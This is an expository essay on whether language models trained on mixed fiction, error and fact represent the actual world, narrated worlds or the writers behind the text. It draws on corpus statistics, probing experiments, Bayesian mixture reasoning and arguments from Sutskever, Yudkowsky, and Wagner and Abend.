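# Fiction, falsehood and disagreement in training text: which world a language model models

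## What the training text contains and what it is to model a world

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers make one by feeding a neural network a very large collection of documents and adjusting the network's internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next at each point in each document. People wrote these documents for other purposes, and they include encyclopedia articles, novels, court transcripts, adverts, sincere mistakes, deliberate lies, and reports that were accurate when written but no longer are. Very few are labelled by kind. Models trained on this mixture can still answer many factual questions correctly, and they can also continue a fairy tale in which the animals talk. This raises the question of whether such a model models the world as it is, the worlds that texts describe, or the beliefs of the people who wrote them.

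### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024), a lecture by an MIT computer scientist, describes how they work. The network turns each token of the input into a long list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers that mix information between tokens, and uses the final list for the last token to give every possible next token a probability. The lists of numbers inside the network are called its activations. Training a model to make those probabilities accurate is called next-token prediction.

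"Good" has an exact meaning here. The cross-entropy loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next, and training pushes the average loss down. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the words "The capital of Australia is" occur in 100 documents, and that "Canberra" follows in 80 of them and "Sydney" in 20. A model that gives Canberra probability *p* and Sydney the rest has an average loss of

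−0.8 ln *p* − 0.2 ln(1 − *p*),

which is lowest at *p* = 0.8, where it comes to about 0.50. A model that puts 0.99 on Canberra, the right answer, has a loss of about 0.93.

So in this small case, confidence in the true answer nearly doubles the loss. The loss is calculated from the model's probabilities and the tokens on the page, not from facts about Australia. The truth can affect it only by influencing what people write. That influence may well be large, since people who write about capital cities have often looked them up.

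*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) describes a "classic view" that a model tends to produce whichever statement is most frequent, true or not. This view is roughly right about the loss, but the frequencies that matter are those of continuations of the particular text so far. The same five words have different continuations in a school atlas and in a thread of laughably wrong quiz answers, so a model that distinguishes the two contexts will have a lower loss than one that doesn't.

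A model with only this training is a base model. Chat assistants also go through a later stage, post-training, which changes how the model answers but starts from what it has already learned through prediction.

### What the web consists of

Most of the training text comes from the web, and much of that from Common Crawl, an archive maintained by a non-profit of the same name. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at over 300 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion more added each month. Its most frequent domains in December 2025 included blogspot.com, wikipedia.org, ebay.com and fandom.com. Fandom.com hosts fan-written wikis, largely about games, films and series, so a good deal of text that looks and reads like an encyclopedia describes places that do not exist. The archive lacks pages behind a login, which include a lot of social media.

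Developers discard most of the web text they crawl. Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) began *Essential-Web v1.0* with 248.4 billion crawled documents. Removing duplicates, nearly all non-English documents, and pages that failed their quality rules left 23.6 billion, or about 24 trillion tokens.

The best available figures for genre come from *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), which sorted a cleaned Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats and measured how each of two popular quality filters changes the mix. One filter, FineWeb-Edu, keeps pages that score high for educational value, and the other, DCLM-fasttext, keeps pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table gives ten of the formats.

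| Format | Cleaned corpus (%) | After FineWeb-Edu (%) | After DCLM-fasttext (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product page | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| News article | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment section | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Nonfiction writing (essays, editorials, memoirs) | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Knowledge article (Wikipedia and similar) | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
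| Spam and adverts | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

Before filtering, personal blogs outweigh reference articles by more than six to one. Declared fiction is a small part of the web, and the second filter leaves about four times as much of it as the first. Neither filter tests whether a page is true, though FineWeb-Edu favours the kinds of page whose writers tend to check their facts.

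These percentages are approximate, especially small ones such as the share of creative writing, because they come from a classifier trained to imitate the labels that a much larger language model gave to sample pages. On pages where the large model was confident of the format, the classifier agreed with it 91.8% of the time on average, and 80.5% of the time for the format it handled worst. Training text also comes from outside the web. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), which describes a commercial model, lists book excerpts, encyclopedia entries, academic papers and code alongside web pages, and books may contribute far more fiction than the web does. The paper also reports running its own classifier on open web data and finding that most of it was adverts, lifestyle news, and entertainment or sports news. This is hard to reconcile with the table, probably because the paper's categories mix a page's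 topic with its format.

The mix of text types also varies by language. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) reports that news dominates every South Slavic national web, but forums supply 10 to 13% of the Bulgarian, Serbian and Slovenian texts and a smaller share of the Bosnian and Macedonian ones.

None of these surveys counts false sentences. Hojel and colleagues come closest, with a label for "technical correctness" that runs from "technically flawed" to "exceptionally correct". The label applies to whole documents, and a page's correctness proved much harder to judge from its text than its type was. The language model that produced their training labels agreed with two reference models at 0.86 on type but only 0.52 on correctness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

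### Six ways to miss the present world

The capital of Australia is a convenient test case because texts name different cities for different reasons. Reference works correctly name Canberra. Many people say it is Sydney, the largest city, and some of them write this down. Melbourne was the seat of the federal government from federation in 1901 until Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927, so a newspaper from 1920 could correctly place the government in Melbourne and describe Canberra as a capital still under construction. A novelist can also put the capital of a fictional Australia anywhere.

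The same sentence, "Sydney is the capital of Australia", can be fiction, an error or a lie. In a novel about an alternative Australia it is fiction, because the novelist makes no claim about the real country and expects readers to understand that. The sentence is true of the narrated world, meaning the state of affairs that the text presents as holding. In a travel blog it is more likely an honest error, since the blogger asserts and believes it. If an estate agent who knows better writes it to impress a foreign buyer, it is a lie, which differs from the blogger's error only in what the writer believes and intends.

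Propaganda is organised persuasion for a cause or a government. It is hard to classify because it can consist of falsehoods, true statements chosen to mislead, or both, and its writers may believe every word. For a predictor, its distinguishing feature is coordination, because many documents repeat the same claims and make them look better attested than they are.

A true report can also quote a false statement. A teacher who writes "half my pupils put down that Sydney is the capital" has reported the world accurately, but the sentence contains the same false clause, word for word, as the blog. Other statements become outdated. "The federal parliament sits in Melbourne" was correct in 1920 but is wrong now, and if the page has lost its date, there may be nothing in the sentence to show that it is old.

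Readers usually cope with fiction, falsehood and disagreement by using frames, which are signals of how to take a claim, such as quotation marks, a dateline, "Chapter One" or the phrase "it is a common myth that". Frames are text too, so a model can learn from them, but they do not always survive in the training data. Turning a web page into plain text can cut off paragraphs or drop the material around them. This happens often enough that Hojel and colleagues label documents for missing content.

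Research on truthfulness tends to cover only part of this subject. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with facts on which most experts in a field agree, and untruthful text as plausible but incorrect information that could mislead. They contrast a US Centers for Disease Control statement that most studies suggest COVID vaccines are safe with a claim on InfoWars, a conspiracy site, that contaminants in the shots can trigger cancer. The definition works for errors, lies and much propaganda, but it has little to do with novels, which don't mislead readers, and it doesn't specify the date at which experts must agree.

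### What it means for a model to represent something

Whether a model represents something, such as the capital of Australia, depends on its activations as well as its answers. Two methods provide evidence about this.

The first is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from the model's activations without changing the model. Andreas describes a test in which the model reads the starting contents of beakers of coloured liquid, then a series of instructions to pour and mix. The final contents appear nowhere in the text, so a model has to track them in some form to avoid predicting an instruction to empty a beaker that is already empty. A probe recovered the final state of individual beakers about 75% of the time. In text adventure games, which involve opening doors and picking up objects, the figure was 95 to 97%.

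The probe in this work is linear, meaning that it only multiplies the activations by a fixed table of numbers. A more powerful classifier might work out the state of the beakers by itself, so its success would reveal little about the model. The linear probe's 75% result still needs to be compared with simple baselines. Guessing that no beaker ever changes already gives 63%, and a probe on a network with random, untrained weights also does better than one might expect. A probe can also detect something that merely correlates with the property of interest. For example, if someone walked through a door, the door must have been open, so a probe for one of these facts may in effect be detecting the other.

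The second method, intervention, addresses that worry by altering the activations and observing the output. Andreas and his colleagues used two documents, one in which a first beaker ends up empty and another in which a second beaker does. They combined the first beaker's activations from the first document with the second beaker's activations from the second. No input text had produced this combination, yet the model's continuations were more often consistent with both beakers being empty than with either original document.

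The same approach partly works on facts learned in training. When a prompt stated that Sundar Pichai works for Apple, GPT-J, a fairly small open model, still called him the CEO of Google. Shifting the activations for his name along the direction the probe had found made the model write that he worked at Apple, though as a vice-president. An attempt to make the model place Vladimir Putin in Denmark failed.

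A model represents something when a probe can read it from the activations and altering what the probe reads changes the output to match. This test can still miss information that a model has. Andreas reports that a linear approximation captures how models retrieve a country's largest city but not a company's chief executive, even where the models answer correctly. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. A model's answers can also contradict its activations. It may encode that the musician Sting is not a police officer and still answer "yes" when asked whether he is one.

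The three main candidates for what a model trained on mixed text represents are the actual world, the narrated world and a population of sources, and one network could contain some of each. If the model represents the actual world, it builds a single record of how things are, with Canberra as the capital of Australia, because otherwise unrelated documents share the facts. If it represents the narrated world, it infers the situation each document describes, so inside the novel the capital is whichever city the novelist chose. Andreas has this in mind when he treats a story as evidence about a hidden state of affairs. Joshi and colleagues start from the third candidate, a population of sources, meaning the writers, institutions, genres and periods that produce documents. On this account, the model infers what kind of source it is reading and continues as that source would, with Canberra for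 the atlas and Sydney for the careless blogger.

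## What the best possible predictor of mixed sources has to keep track of

A few lines of probability are enough to work out how a model would behave if it tracked a population of sources perfectly. Suppose that every document comes from exactly one source. Source *s* supplies a share *p*(*s*) of the corpus and produces any particular text with probability *p*(text | *s*). The corpus as a whole is then a mixture,

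*p*(text) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) *p*(text | *s*),

where Σₛ means adding up over all the sources. The source is a latent variable, which is a quantity that appears nowhere in the data but helps to explain them.

The probability of a next token is the probability of the text so far with that token added, divided by the probability of the text so far. Writing both as sums over sources and rearranging gives the rule

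*p*(next | text so far) = Σₛ *p*(*s* | text so far) *p*(next | *s*, text so far).

The best predictor averages the predictions that would be right for each source, giving more weight to the sources that the text so far makes likely. Statisticians call these weights, *p*(*s* | text so far), the posterior. Each weight is the source's share of the corpus multiplied by the probability that this source would have produced the text so far, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1. The predictor's probabilities equal the real frequencies of the continuations, so no other rule has a lower average loss on this corpus.

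### The capital of Australia, with three sources

The table gives invented figures for how three sources complete "The capital of Australia is".

| Source | Share of corpus | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference works | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Careless posts | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Documents from before 1927 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With no other context, the weights equal the shares, so Canberra gets 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.69, Sydney gets 0.19 and Melbourne gets 0.12.

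Now suppose that the document opens with an old-fashioned dateline, which occurs with probability 0.001 in reference works, 0.001 in careless posts and 0.2 in documents from before 1927. Multiplying these probabilities by the sources' shares gives 0.0005, 0.0004 and 0.02, which rescale to posterior weights of about 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96. The probability of Melbourne rises to about 0.91, while Sydney's falls to 0.06 and Canberra's to 0.03. The dateline contains no information about Australia, so it changes the answer only by changing which source the text probably came from.

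A cue for carelessness has a milder effect. If a run of misspellings has probability 0.001 in reference works, 0.05 in careless posts and 0.0001 in the old documents, the predictor gives the careless posts 0.975 of the weight, but it still assigns Canberra a probability of 0.51 and Sydney 0.44. These careless writers give the correct answer more often than any single wrong one, so even a perfect imitation of them favours the correct answer.

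The 0.69 is a frequency in text, not the probability that Canberra is the capital. Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* that the two are equal only if the text consists entirely of faithful reports. The two can differ even when writers are honest. For example, Wagner and Abend cite a finding that models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

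In this example, telling a predictor the source roughly halves its average loss on the name of the city, from about 0.83 when it knows only the shares to about 0.42. The extra loss per token from not being told also shrinks as a document gets longer. Since *p*(text) is at least *p*(*s*) *p*(text | *s*), the extra loss over the whole document can't exceed −ln *p*(*s*), which is 2.3 for the old documents, whatever their length. With *N* equally common sources the limit is ln *N*, or ln(*N*)/*T* per token in a document of *T* tokens. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports a bound of the same form for mixtures of transformers, the type of network behind most current language models.

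*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) studies a simple version of the problem, in which transformers were trained on sequences of coin tosses. Each sequence came from one of *N* biased coins, so the transformers only had to infer which coin was in use. When there were many coins, the net loss fell roughly as a power of the number of tosses already seen.

### Which distinctions a predictor can discard

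A posterior over every writer on the web would be enormous, and much of it would be useless for prediction. Computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed to study patterns in random processes, specifies exactly what a predictor can discard. Two histories are predictively equivalent if every possible future has the same probability after either one. The groups of equivalent histories are called the process's causal states.

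*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001) proves that the causal state predicts the future as well as the entire past does, and that no equally accurate scheme needs less memory. Any scheme that matches the causal states on both accuracy and memory must group histories in the same way, except for histories with zero probability. The proofs assume an endless process whose statistics never change. Documents begin and end, so the theorems don't apply to them directly, though the definition of equivalence still makes sense.

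The best possible predictor needs to keep track of a fact about a writer only if it helps predict the text. If a lying estate agent and a mistaken blogger produced documents that were statistically identical from start to finish, the predictor wouldn't need to distinguish them. It has to do so only because liars and people who are honestly mistaken tend to write different things elsewhere in their documents, such as the agent's sales pitch.

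The best predictor has to predict every possible future, not only the next token. Suppose 45% of careless writers always say Sydney, 50% always say Canberra and 5% always say Melbourne. Now suppose instead that each careless writer picks a city afresh at every mention, with those same probabilities. The two populations give identical predictions for the first mention in a careless post. After one "Sydney", however, the chance that the next mention will also be Sydney is 1 in the first population and 0.45 in the second. Because a fixed belief persists across mentions, unlike a random error, the predictor has to keep track of it even when it doesn't affect the next token. Shalizi and Crutchfield warn that their minimality result holds only for this hardest task, predicting futures of all lengths. A predictor of only a limited stretch could keep track of less information.

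The theorems also give only the minimum that a predictor must track. Shalizi and Crutchfield call schemes that predict as well as the causal states "prescient rivals", and these may split the causal states more finely. A model could keep a record of which writers were lying and predict just as well as it would without one.

### Experiments where the sources are known

Nobody has a complete list of the sources behind the web, so researchers test these ideas on artificial text. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used the mixture of sources to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 ranked "Polish" highest, although nobody had trained it on lists of this kind. They argue that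 predicting biographies in training required the model to infer what sort of document it was reading, and that the same inference finds the pattern the examples share.

Xie and colleagues' formula is the mixture rule with a "concept" in place of a source. Each example multiplies the weight of a wrong concept by a factor that is typically below 1, so that weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. But lists of unrelated examples contain joins that hardly ever occur in real documents. Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction still becomes the best possible one if each example provides more evidence about the concept than these joins take away.

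They then trained small networks on 1,000 documents generated from five concepts, about 10 million tokens in all. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but it stayed flat when the training text had only one concept. The networks also failed on prompts from concepts outside the five. The networks had learned to select among familiar sources, which is all the mixture rule guarantees.

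Large models follow the rule less closely. If the order of observations carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it would make after one more observation. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply expert judgement, cites work from the same year that found language models violate this condition. Similarly, rearranging the same four examples could change the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' small transformers by 10 to 40%.

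All of this concerns outputs. To look inside a network, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses text generated by hidden Markov models. These machines move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An ideal observer who knows the machine but can't see its state keeps a probability for each state, and this list of probabilities is the observer's belief state. After each token, the observer multiplies the list by a table of the machine's transition probabilities for that token and rescales the result to add up to 1.

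One of the machines has three states, so every belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points that the observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the machine's output and fitted a linear map from its 64 activation values per token to the ideal beliefs. The fractal appeared in the map's output, even when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and checked it on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the fractal collapsed to a point in the middle of the triangle, so the map hadn't simply imposed the shape.

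A second machine emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction and differ only in what they imply about later tokens. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but poorly matched those between the next-token predictions (*R*² = 0.31). So the network kept distinctions that matter only for later tokens, and it spread them across layers. The map worked when it used all the layers together but failed when it used any one layer alone.

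*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) later traced the patterns to a restricted form of belief updating that the network's attention layers carry out. For mixed text, Shai and colleagues suggest that a model must infer both which user or writer it is reading and what state that writer is in, but they did not test this. The nearest test is a small experiment in Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), which recovered the type of author from the activations of a network trained on a self-contradictory encyclopedia.

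### When a shared world is worth tracking

So far the actual world has played no part in the rule. Each source has its own habits, and nothing links Canberra in an atlas to Canberra in a blog. To add the link, let *w* stand for the state of the world and let every source's text depend on it:

*p*(text) = Σ_w *p*(*w*) Σₛ *p*(*s*) *p*(text | *s*, *w*).

The sum is still a distribution over text, so a large enough table of what each source tends to write would reproduce it without including *w*. Tracking *w* is useful because it can make the table shorter.

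Suppose that a model has to store the usual answers of ten sources to many factual questions, each with four possible answers. Choosing one of four takes 2 bits, so storing every source separately costs 20 bits per question. The alternative is to store one shared answer for 2 bits and then record only where each source departs from it. For a source that departs on a fraction *e* of questions, this record costs

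−*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) + *e* log₂ 3

bits per question, where the last term says which of the three other answers the source gives. At *e* = 0.1 this comes to about 0.63 bits, and the total for ten sources falls from 20 bits to 8.3. Two sources are enough for a small saving (3.3 bits against 4). With only one source, the shared answer costs more than it saves.

The shared answer *w* is also useless when the sources have nothing in common. At *e* = 0.75 the sources agree with it no more often than chance, so the record takes the full 2 bits per source, and storing *w* adds 2 bits without shortening the record. Unconnected novels are close to this case in their invented places and people.

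This is a simple use of the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) connects the principle to causal states. Next-token training doesn't penalize a model for storing more, though, so the pressure toward a shared answer has to be indirect. It comes from limited capacity and from new text, because a shared answer lets a model predict what a source will write about a question that source has never addressed.

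The calculation doesn't require the shared answer to be true. If seven of the ten sources repeat the same myth, storing the myth as the shared answer saves the most. Storing *w* also doesn't amount to believing it. Andreas argues that a model trained on writers with incompatible beliefs need not, as a whole, hold a belief about any proposition. Such a model could still get the saving by using *w* as a common reference for imitating every writer.

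A state of the world can also be uncertain within a single document. In a trial transcript, for example, several witnesses might say whether the defendant was at home, each independently right 90% of the time, with even odds at the start. Once one witness has said "at home", the next will say so with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A predictor can get this number from a belief about where the defendant was or from a tally of the testimony. The tally is enough because the odds that the defendant was at home are 9 to the power of the number of "at home" answers minus the number of "away" answers. If that difference is 2, the odds are 81 to 1. Predictors using either method therefore produce the same text.

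### From the right outputs to the right internals

The tally shows why an argument from optimal prediction can't establish by itself what is inside a model. Shai and colleagues mention another example, a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the machine with the two random bits perfectly but has no linear map of the belief states. The theory of optimal prediction suggested that trained networks would have such a map but did not guarantee it, so it took experiments to discover that they do.

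Real models are also too small to be optimal. Shai and colleagues accept that, for natural language, a full belief state would have more dimensions than the activations do, so a model would have to compress it. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied one form of compression using tokens generated from five independent hidden processes with three dimensions each. A joint belief about all five varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations. Wider networks also tended to represent the beliefs separately, even though they had room for the joint version.

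When the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, separate beliefs were no longer enough, because each token now carried linked information about all five processes. The networks still settled on about 10 dimensions early in training, then expanded later if the noise was strong enough. Something similar could happen with sources. "The capital is Melbourne" may come from an old document or a careless one, so later evidence that the document is modern should raise the chance that its writer is careless. A predictor that tracks date and care separately loses that connection.

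Training also does little to teach a model distinctions that rarely matter. In the three-source example, ignoring the old dateline adds about 1.7 to the loss whenever it appears, but it appears in only 2% of documents, so the average loss rises by about 0.04. A model can therefore have a nearly perfect average loss and still be badly wrong about a rare kind of source.

Xie and colleagues' results include a case of this. Their 12-layer and 16-layer transformers had the same loss of 1.33 on ordinary text from one version of the dataset, but in-context accuracies of 81% and 85%. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be chance. An LSTM, an older type of network, provides a firmer comparison. Its loss was slightly worse, at 1.35, but its in-context accuracy was 96%. Prompts made of examples are rare under the training distribution, and loss on ordinary text is a poor guide to how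 well a model handles them.

Stronger evidence comes from an intervention in *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026), which trained transformers on the joint output of two simulated agents that respond to each other. A linear probe recovered a separate belief about each agent. When the researchers replaced the network's belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence, the output moved about 98% of the way to the prediction that the new belief implied. The method did not work on every process they tried.

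One of their theorems shows that any process producing two paired streams of symbols can be described as two agents responding to each other, whatever actually produced the streams. So finding two separable "agents" in a network is evidence that the network uses this description, but a single author could still have written both sides of the dialogue.

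## The case for the actual world

In the calculation with ten sources, a single shared answer shortened the model whenever the sources overlapped enough, and the answer did not have to be true. Several people who build or study language models think that real text overlaps mainly because its writers live in the same world, so the shared answers will mostly be facts. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

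1. One shared world causes most text, either directly or through the people who write it.
2. This common cause is the cheapest explanation of the regularities that run across documents.
3. Training finds cheap explanations.
4. A good enough predictor of text therefore models the actual world.

The premises about simple explanations are meant to rule out cases where a model of text reveals little about the world. Without them, the argument is only that text models the world and a language model models text, so a language model models the world. The same reasoning would apply to a table of letter frequencies in weather reports. The table models the reports, and the reports model the weather, but nobody could learn from the table whether it rained. The premises exclude the table because letter frequencies predict the reports badly, and a much better predictor would supposedly have to represent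 the rain.

### Text as a projection of the world

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, based the argument on compression. He called text "a projection of the world" in a conversation with Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He said that to compress the correlations in text very well, a network has to learn some representation of the process that produced the text. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, because if a predictor gives a token probability *p*, a suitable code can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits. A lower average loss therefore means a smaller compressed file.

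Sutskever gave two examples. Before the first GPT model, researchers at OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and they found a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. But this unit tracked the reviewer's opinion, and a negative review can describe a good product. The other example is a detective novel that breaks off just as the detective is about to name the culprit. Predicting the name requires understanding the plot, but the crime never happened, so a model could succeed by representing only the narrated world. In both cases, representing something behind the words helps a model predict them. To conclude that this something is usually the actual world, we also need the premise of a shared cause.

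Later that month, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality" that led to it. Patel had asked whether a model trained to predict people could ever surpass them. Sutskever thought it could, because a model that had learned why ordinary people act as they do might extrapolate to how an imaginary person of far greater ability would act.

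Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, makes a related argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He points out that an imitator only has to produce something that a given writer might plausibly have written, while a predictor has to find what the writer actually wrote next, which can be much harder. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict that line after seeing only the product, a model would have to factor the product. Similarly, a scientist can report an experimental result that nobody could have worked out in advance.

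Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays a person so well that she can guess which errors the person will make, without being prone to those errors herself.

A reviewer on the forum that hosts the essay objected that it shows only that the training task is prediction, while its title is a claim about what the trained models are. Yudkowsky accepts that GPT models won't factor large products. A commenter who defended him also conceded that we can infer little from the lowest possible loss about the loss a particular system will reach. The defensible claim is that the training objective keeps rewarding better inference even after a model reaches human ability, which leaves open whether training produces that inference.

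### Laboratory logs, lies and mistakes

A laboratory log is the easiest case for the shared-cause premise. Suppose a log of a heavy ball's falls reads "5 metres, 1.0 seconds", then "20 metres, 2.0 seconds", then "45 metres". The law that fall time grows with the square root of the height appears nowhere in the log. A predictor that has learned this law can put a probability of, say, 0.8 on the correct reading of 3.0 seconds, for a loss of 0.22. One that spreads its probability evenly over fifty possible readings has a loss of 3.9.

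False statements can take as much knowledge to predict as true ones. Suppose a burglar tells the police he was at the cinema. If he is good at lying, he will name a film that was showing that evening, admit to a phone call that the police can trace, and lie only where nobody can check. Someone predicting his statement would benefit from knowing the film listings, the phone records and what he did, even though the statement may reveal none of them.

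Honest mistakes also have causes in the world. People who get the capital of Australia wrong tend to pick Sydney because it is the largest city, and the same habit leads people to pick Istanbul for Turkey or Toronto for Canada. A predictor that represents the sizes of cities can predict this mistake even for a country whose capital is rarely misnamed in the training text.

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives a more ambitious example. A student asks a physics professor a question, the professor thinks in silence, and a transcript records the answer. The page argues that predicting a novel answer accurately involves predicting the silent thoughts, so an AI that could do it would have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. This seems right for a predictor that good. But a model can greatly reduce its loss on the transcript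 by learning the professor's grammar, manner and favourite textbook examples, and it may not improve beyond that.

### Reports and events

Even true reports can give a distorted picture, because people choose what to write about. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads with probability *h*, and that writers record a head with probability *a* and a tail with probability *b*, always accurately. The share of reports that say "heads" is then

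*ha* / (*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*).

If *h* = 0.6 and heads are twice as likely as tails to be written up (both figures are invented), the share of reports that are of heads is 0.75, which is higher than *h* even though every report is true.

The distribution of reports matches the distribution of events when *a* = *b*, that is, when the outcome doesn't affect whether someone writes it down. Wagner and Abend require faithful reporting, a stricter condition that fails when writers lie, observe badly, or leave out what seems obvious. Errors could also cancel out, but only by luck. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that models favour heads even when the prompt says the coin is fair, because "heads" is more common in the training data.

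Forecasts produce a third distribution. A person who knows that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, hasn't seen the toss and wants to be right should always guess heads, so a corpus of such guesses would be 100% heads.

The selective reports depend on the real coin, so they are consistent with the claim that the world causes text, but the selection limits what a predictor can recover from them. Reports with odds of 3 to 1 for heads fit a 60% coin whose heads are twice as likely to be reported as its tails, and they fit a 75% coin whose heads and tails are equally likely to be reported. The loss is the same under either account. To tell the accounts apart, the predictor needs some other kind of text, such as a complete log of every toss, and nobody keeps such a log for many everyday events.

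### Writers' beliefs as the cause

A more serious objection is that a predictor may not need to represent the world at all. In Wagner and Abend's formal model, a writer's beliefs and desires determine what appears on the page, so a predictor that knows them gains nothing from also knowing the state of the world. It could model what people think and want without representing whether they are right. For example, Wagner and Abend describe a model that answers a question about the Earth's shape in line with a 2022 survey of American adults, and so would say that the Earth is flat in about 10% of conversations.

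Defenders can reply that different people's beliefs agree, and that something has to explain the agreement. Often the world explains it, as when thousands of visitors to Canberra see the parliament there. But people also copy one another. If every document came from writers who believed that the Sun circles the Earth, that belief might well be the simplest common explanation of what they wrote about the sky.

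Even this corpus could contain tables of where astronomers had seen the planets, and those positions would reflect the real orbits. Text can carry information beyond its writers' beliefs when they record something they didn't choose, such as an instrument reading, a football score or an experimental result. The case for the actual world is therefore much stronger for records than for hearsay. In the cleaned web corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted, academic writing and news together made up less than 12% of the tokens, and only part of that consists of such records. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a later, second interview with Patel, Sutskever describes the training data as the whole world "as projected by people onto text", which is compatible with this objection.

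Models trained on photographs offer a partial test, because a camera records a scene without holding beliefs about it. Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis treats images and text as partial views of one underlying reality. It predicts that as models improve, they will converge on the same representation of that reality, whatever kind of data they learn from (*Brain-Language Model Alignment*, 2025).

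*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides some of the most direct evidence. The study compared vectors that capture how a model's internal representations affect its output. A single rotation, fitted on some words, approximately mapped one model's vectors onto another's, even for words it wasn't fitted on. The researchers then rotated a word's vector from a text-only language model and added it to a vision-language model's representation of part of an image, which changed which object the model identified there. In an image classifier that had never been trained on text, adding a rotated vector raised the matching object's score above almost all others.

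Measures of how closely whole representations agree have held up less well. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise their similarity scores. When they corrected for this with random permutations, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared. Language and vision models still matched significantly in which items are near neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are.

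Agreement between models also does not establish that they represent reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) prefers a modest reading, on which models may converge on the structure that generates their observations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) calls the stronger, Platonic reading unmotivated. Even the modest reading counts against the idea that language models learn only what writers believe, at least for visible objects such as dogs and cars. It provides little evidence against that idea for capitals, dates or the causes of a war, because photographs don't show them.

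### Cheap explanations may be shallow

A shared world may be the shortest explanation of everything people write, but training rewards short explanations only indirectly. It directly reduces the loss, and a shallow association may reduce the loss almost as much as a model of the world. To complete "The capital of Australia is", a network only needs to associate a few words with "Canberra". A map would help it complete a sentence about whether the Australian parliament lies north or south of Sydney, but such sentences are rare, so the map, like the old dateline, barely changes the average loss.

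A model can also predict better by departing from the rule that governs the world. In *CausalNTP*, Arpit (2026) built an artificial world from a fixed diagram of causes and effects. Each item's value follows from its causes, except that its sign flips with probability *p*. In one version of the training data, an item's effects may appear before the item itself. Arpit proved that the best predictor that ignores these effects gives 1 − 2*p* times the unflipped value, which is 0.8 times that value when *p* = 0.1. The effects help reveal whether the sign flipped, so a predictor that uses them has a lower training loss, but its predictions are further from the unflipped value. The transformers Arpit trained with ordinary next-token prediction behaved like this second predictor.

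Something similar could happen in the log of falling balls. If someone misread 3.0 seconds as 3.5 and used the wrong figure in the summary at the top, a good predictor given the summary should predict 3.5 for the entry. Using the summary makes it more accurate about the document but less accurate about the ball. Still, Arpit's result concerns whether models recover the causal rule, which is only part of modelling the world. A model that works back from effects to causes, as a detective does, may track particular facts very well.

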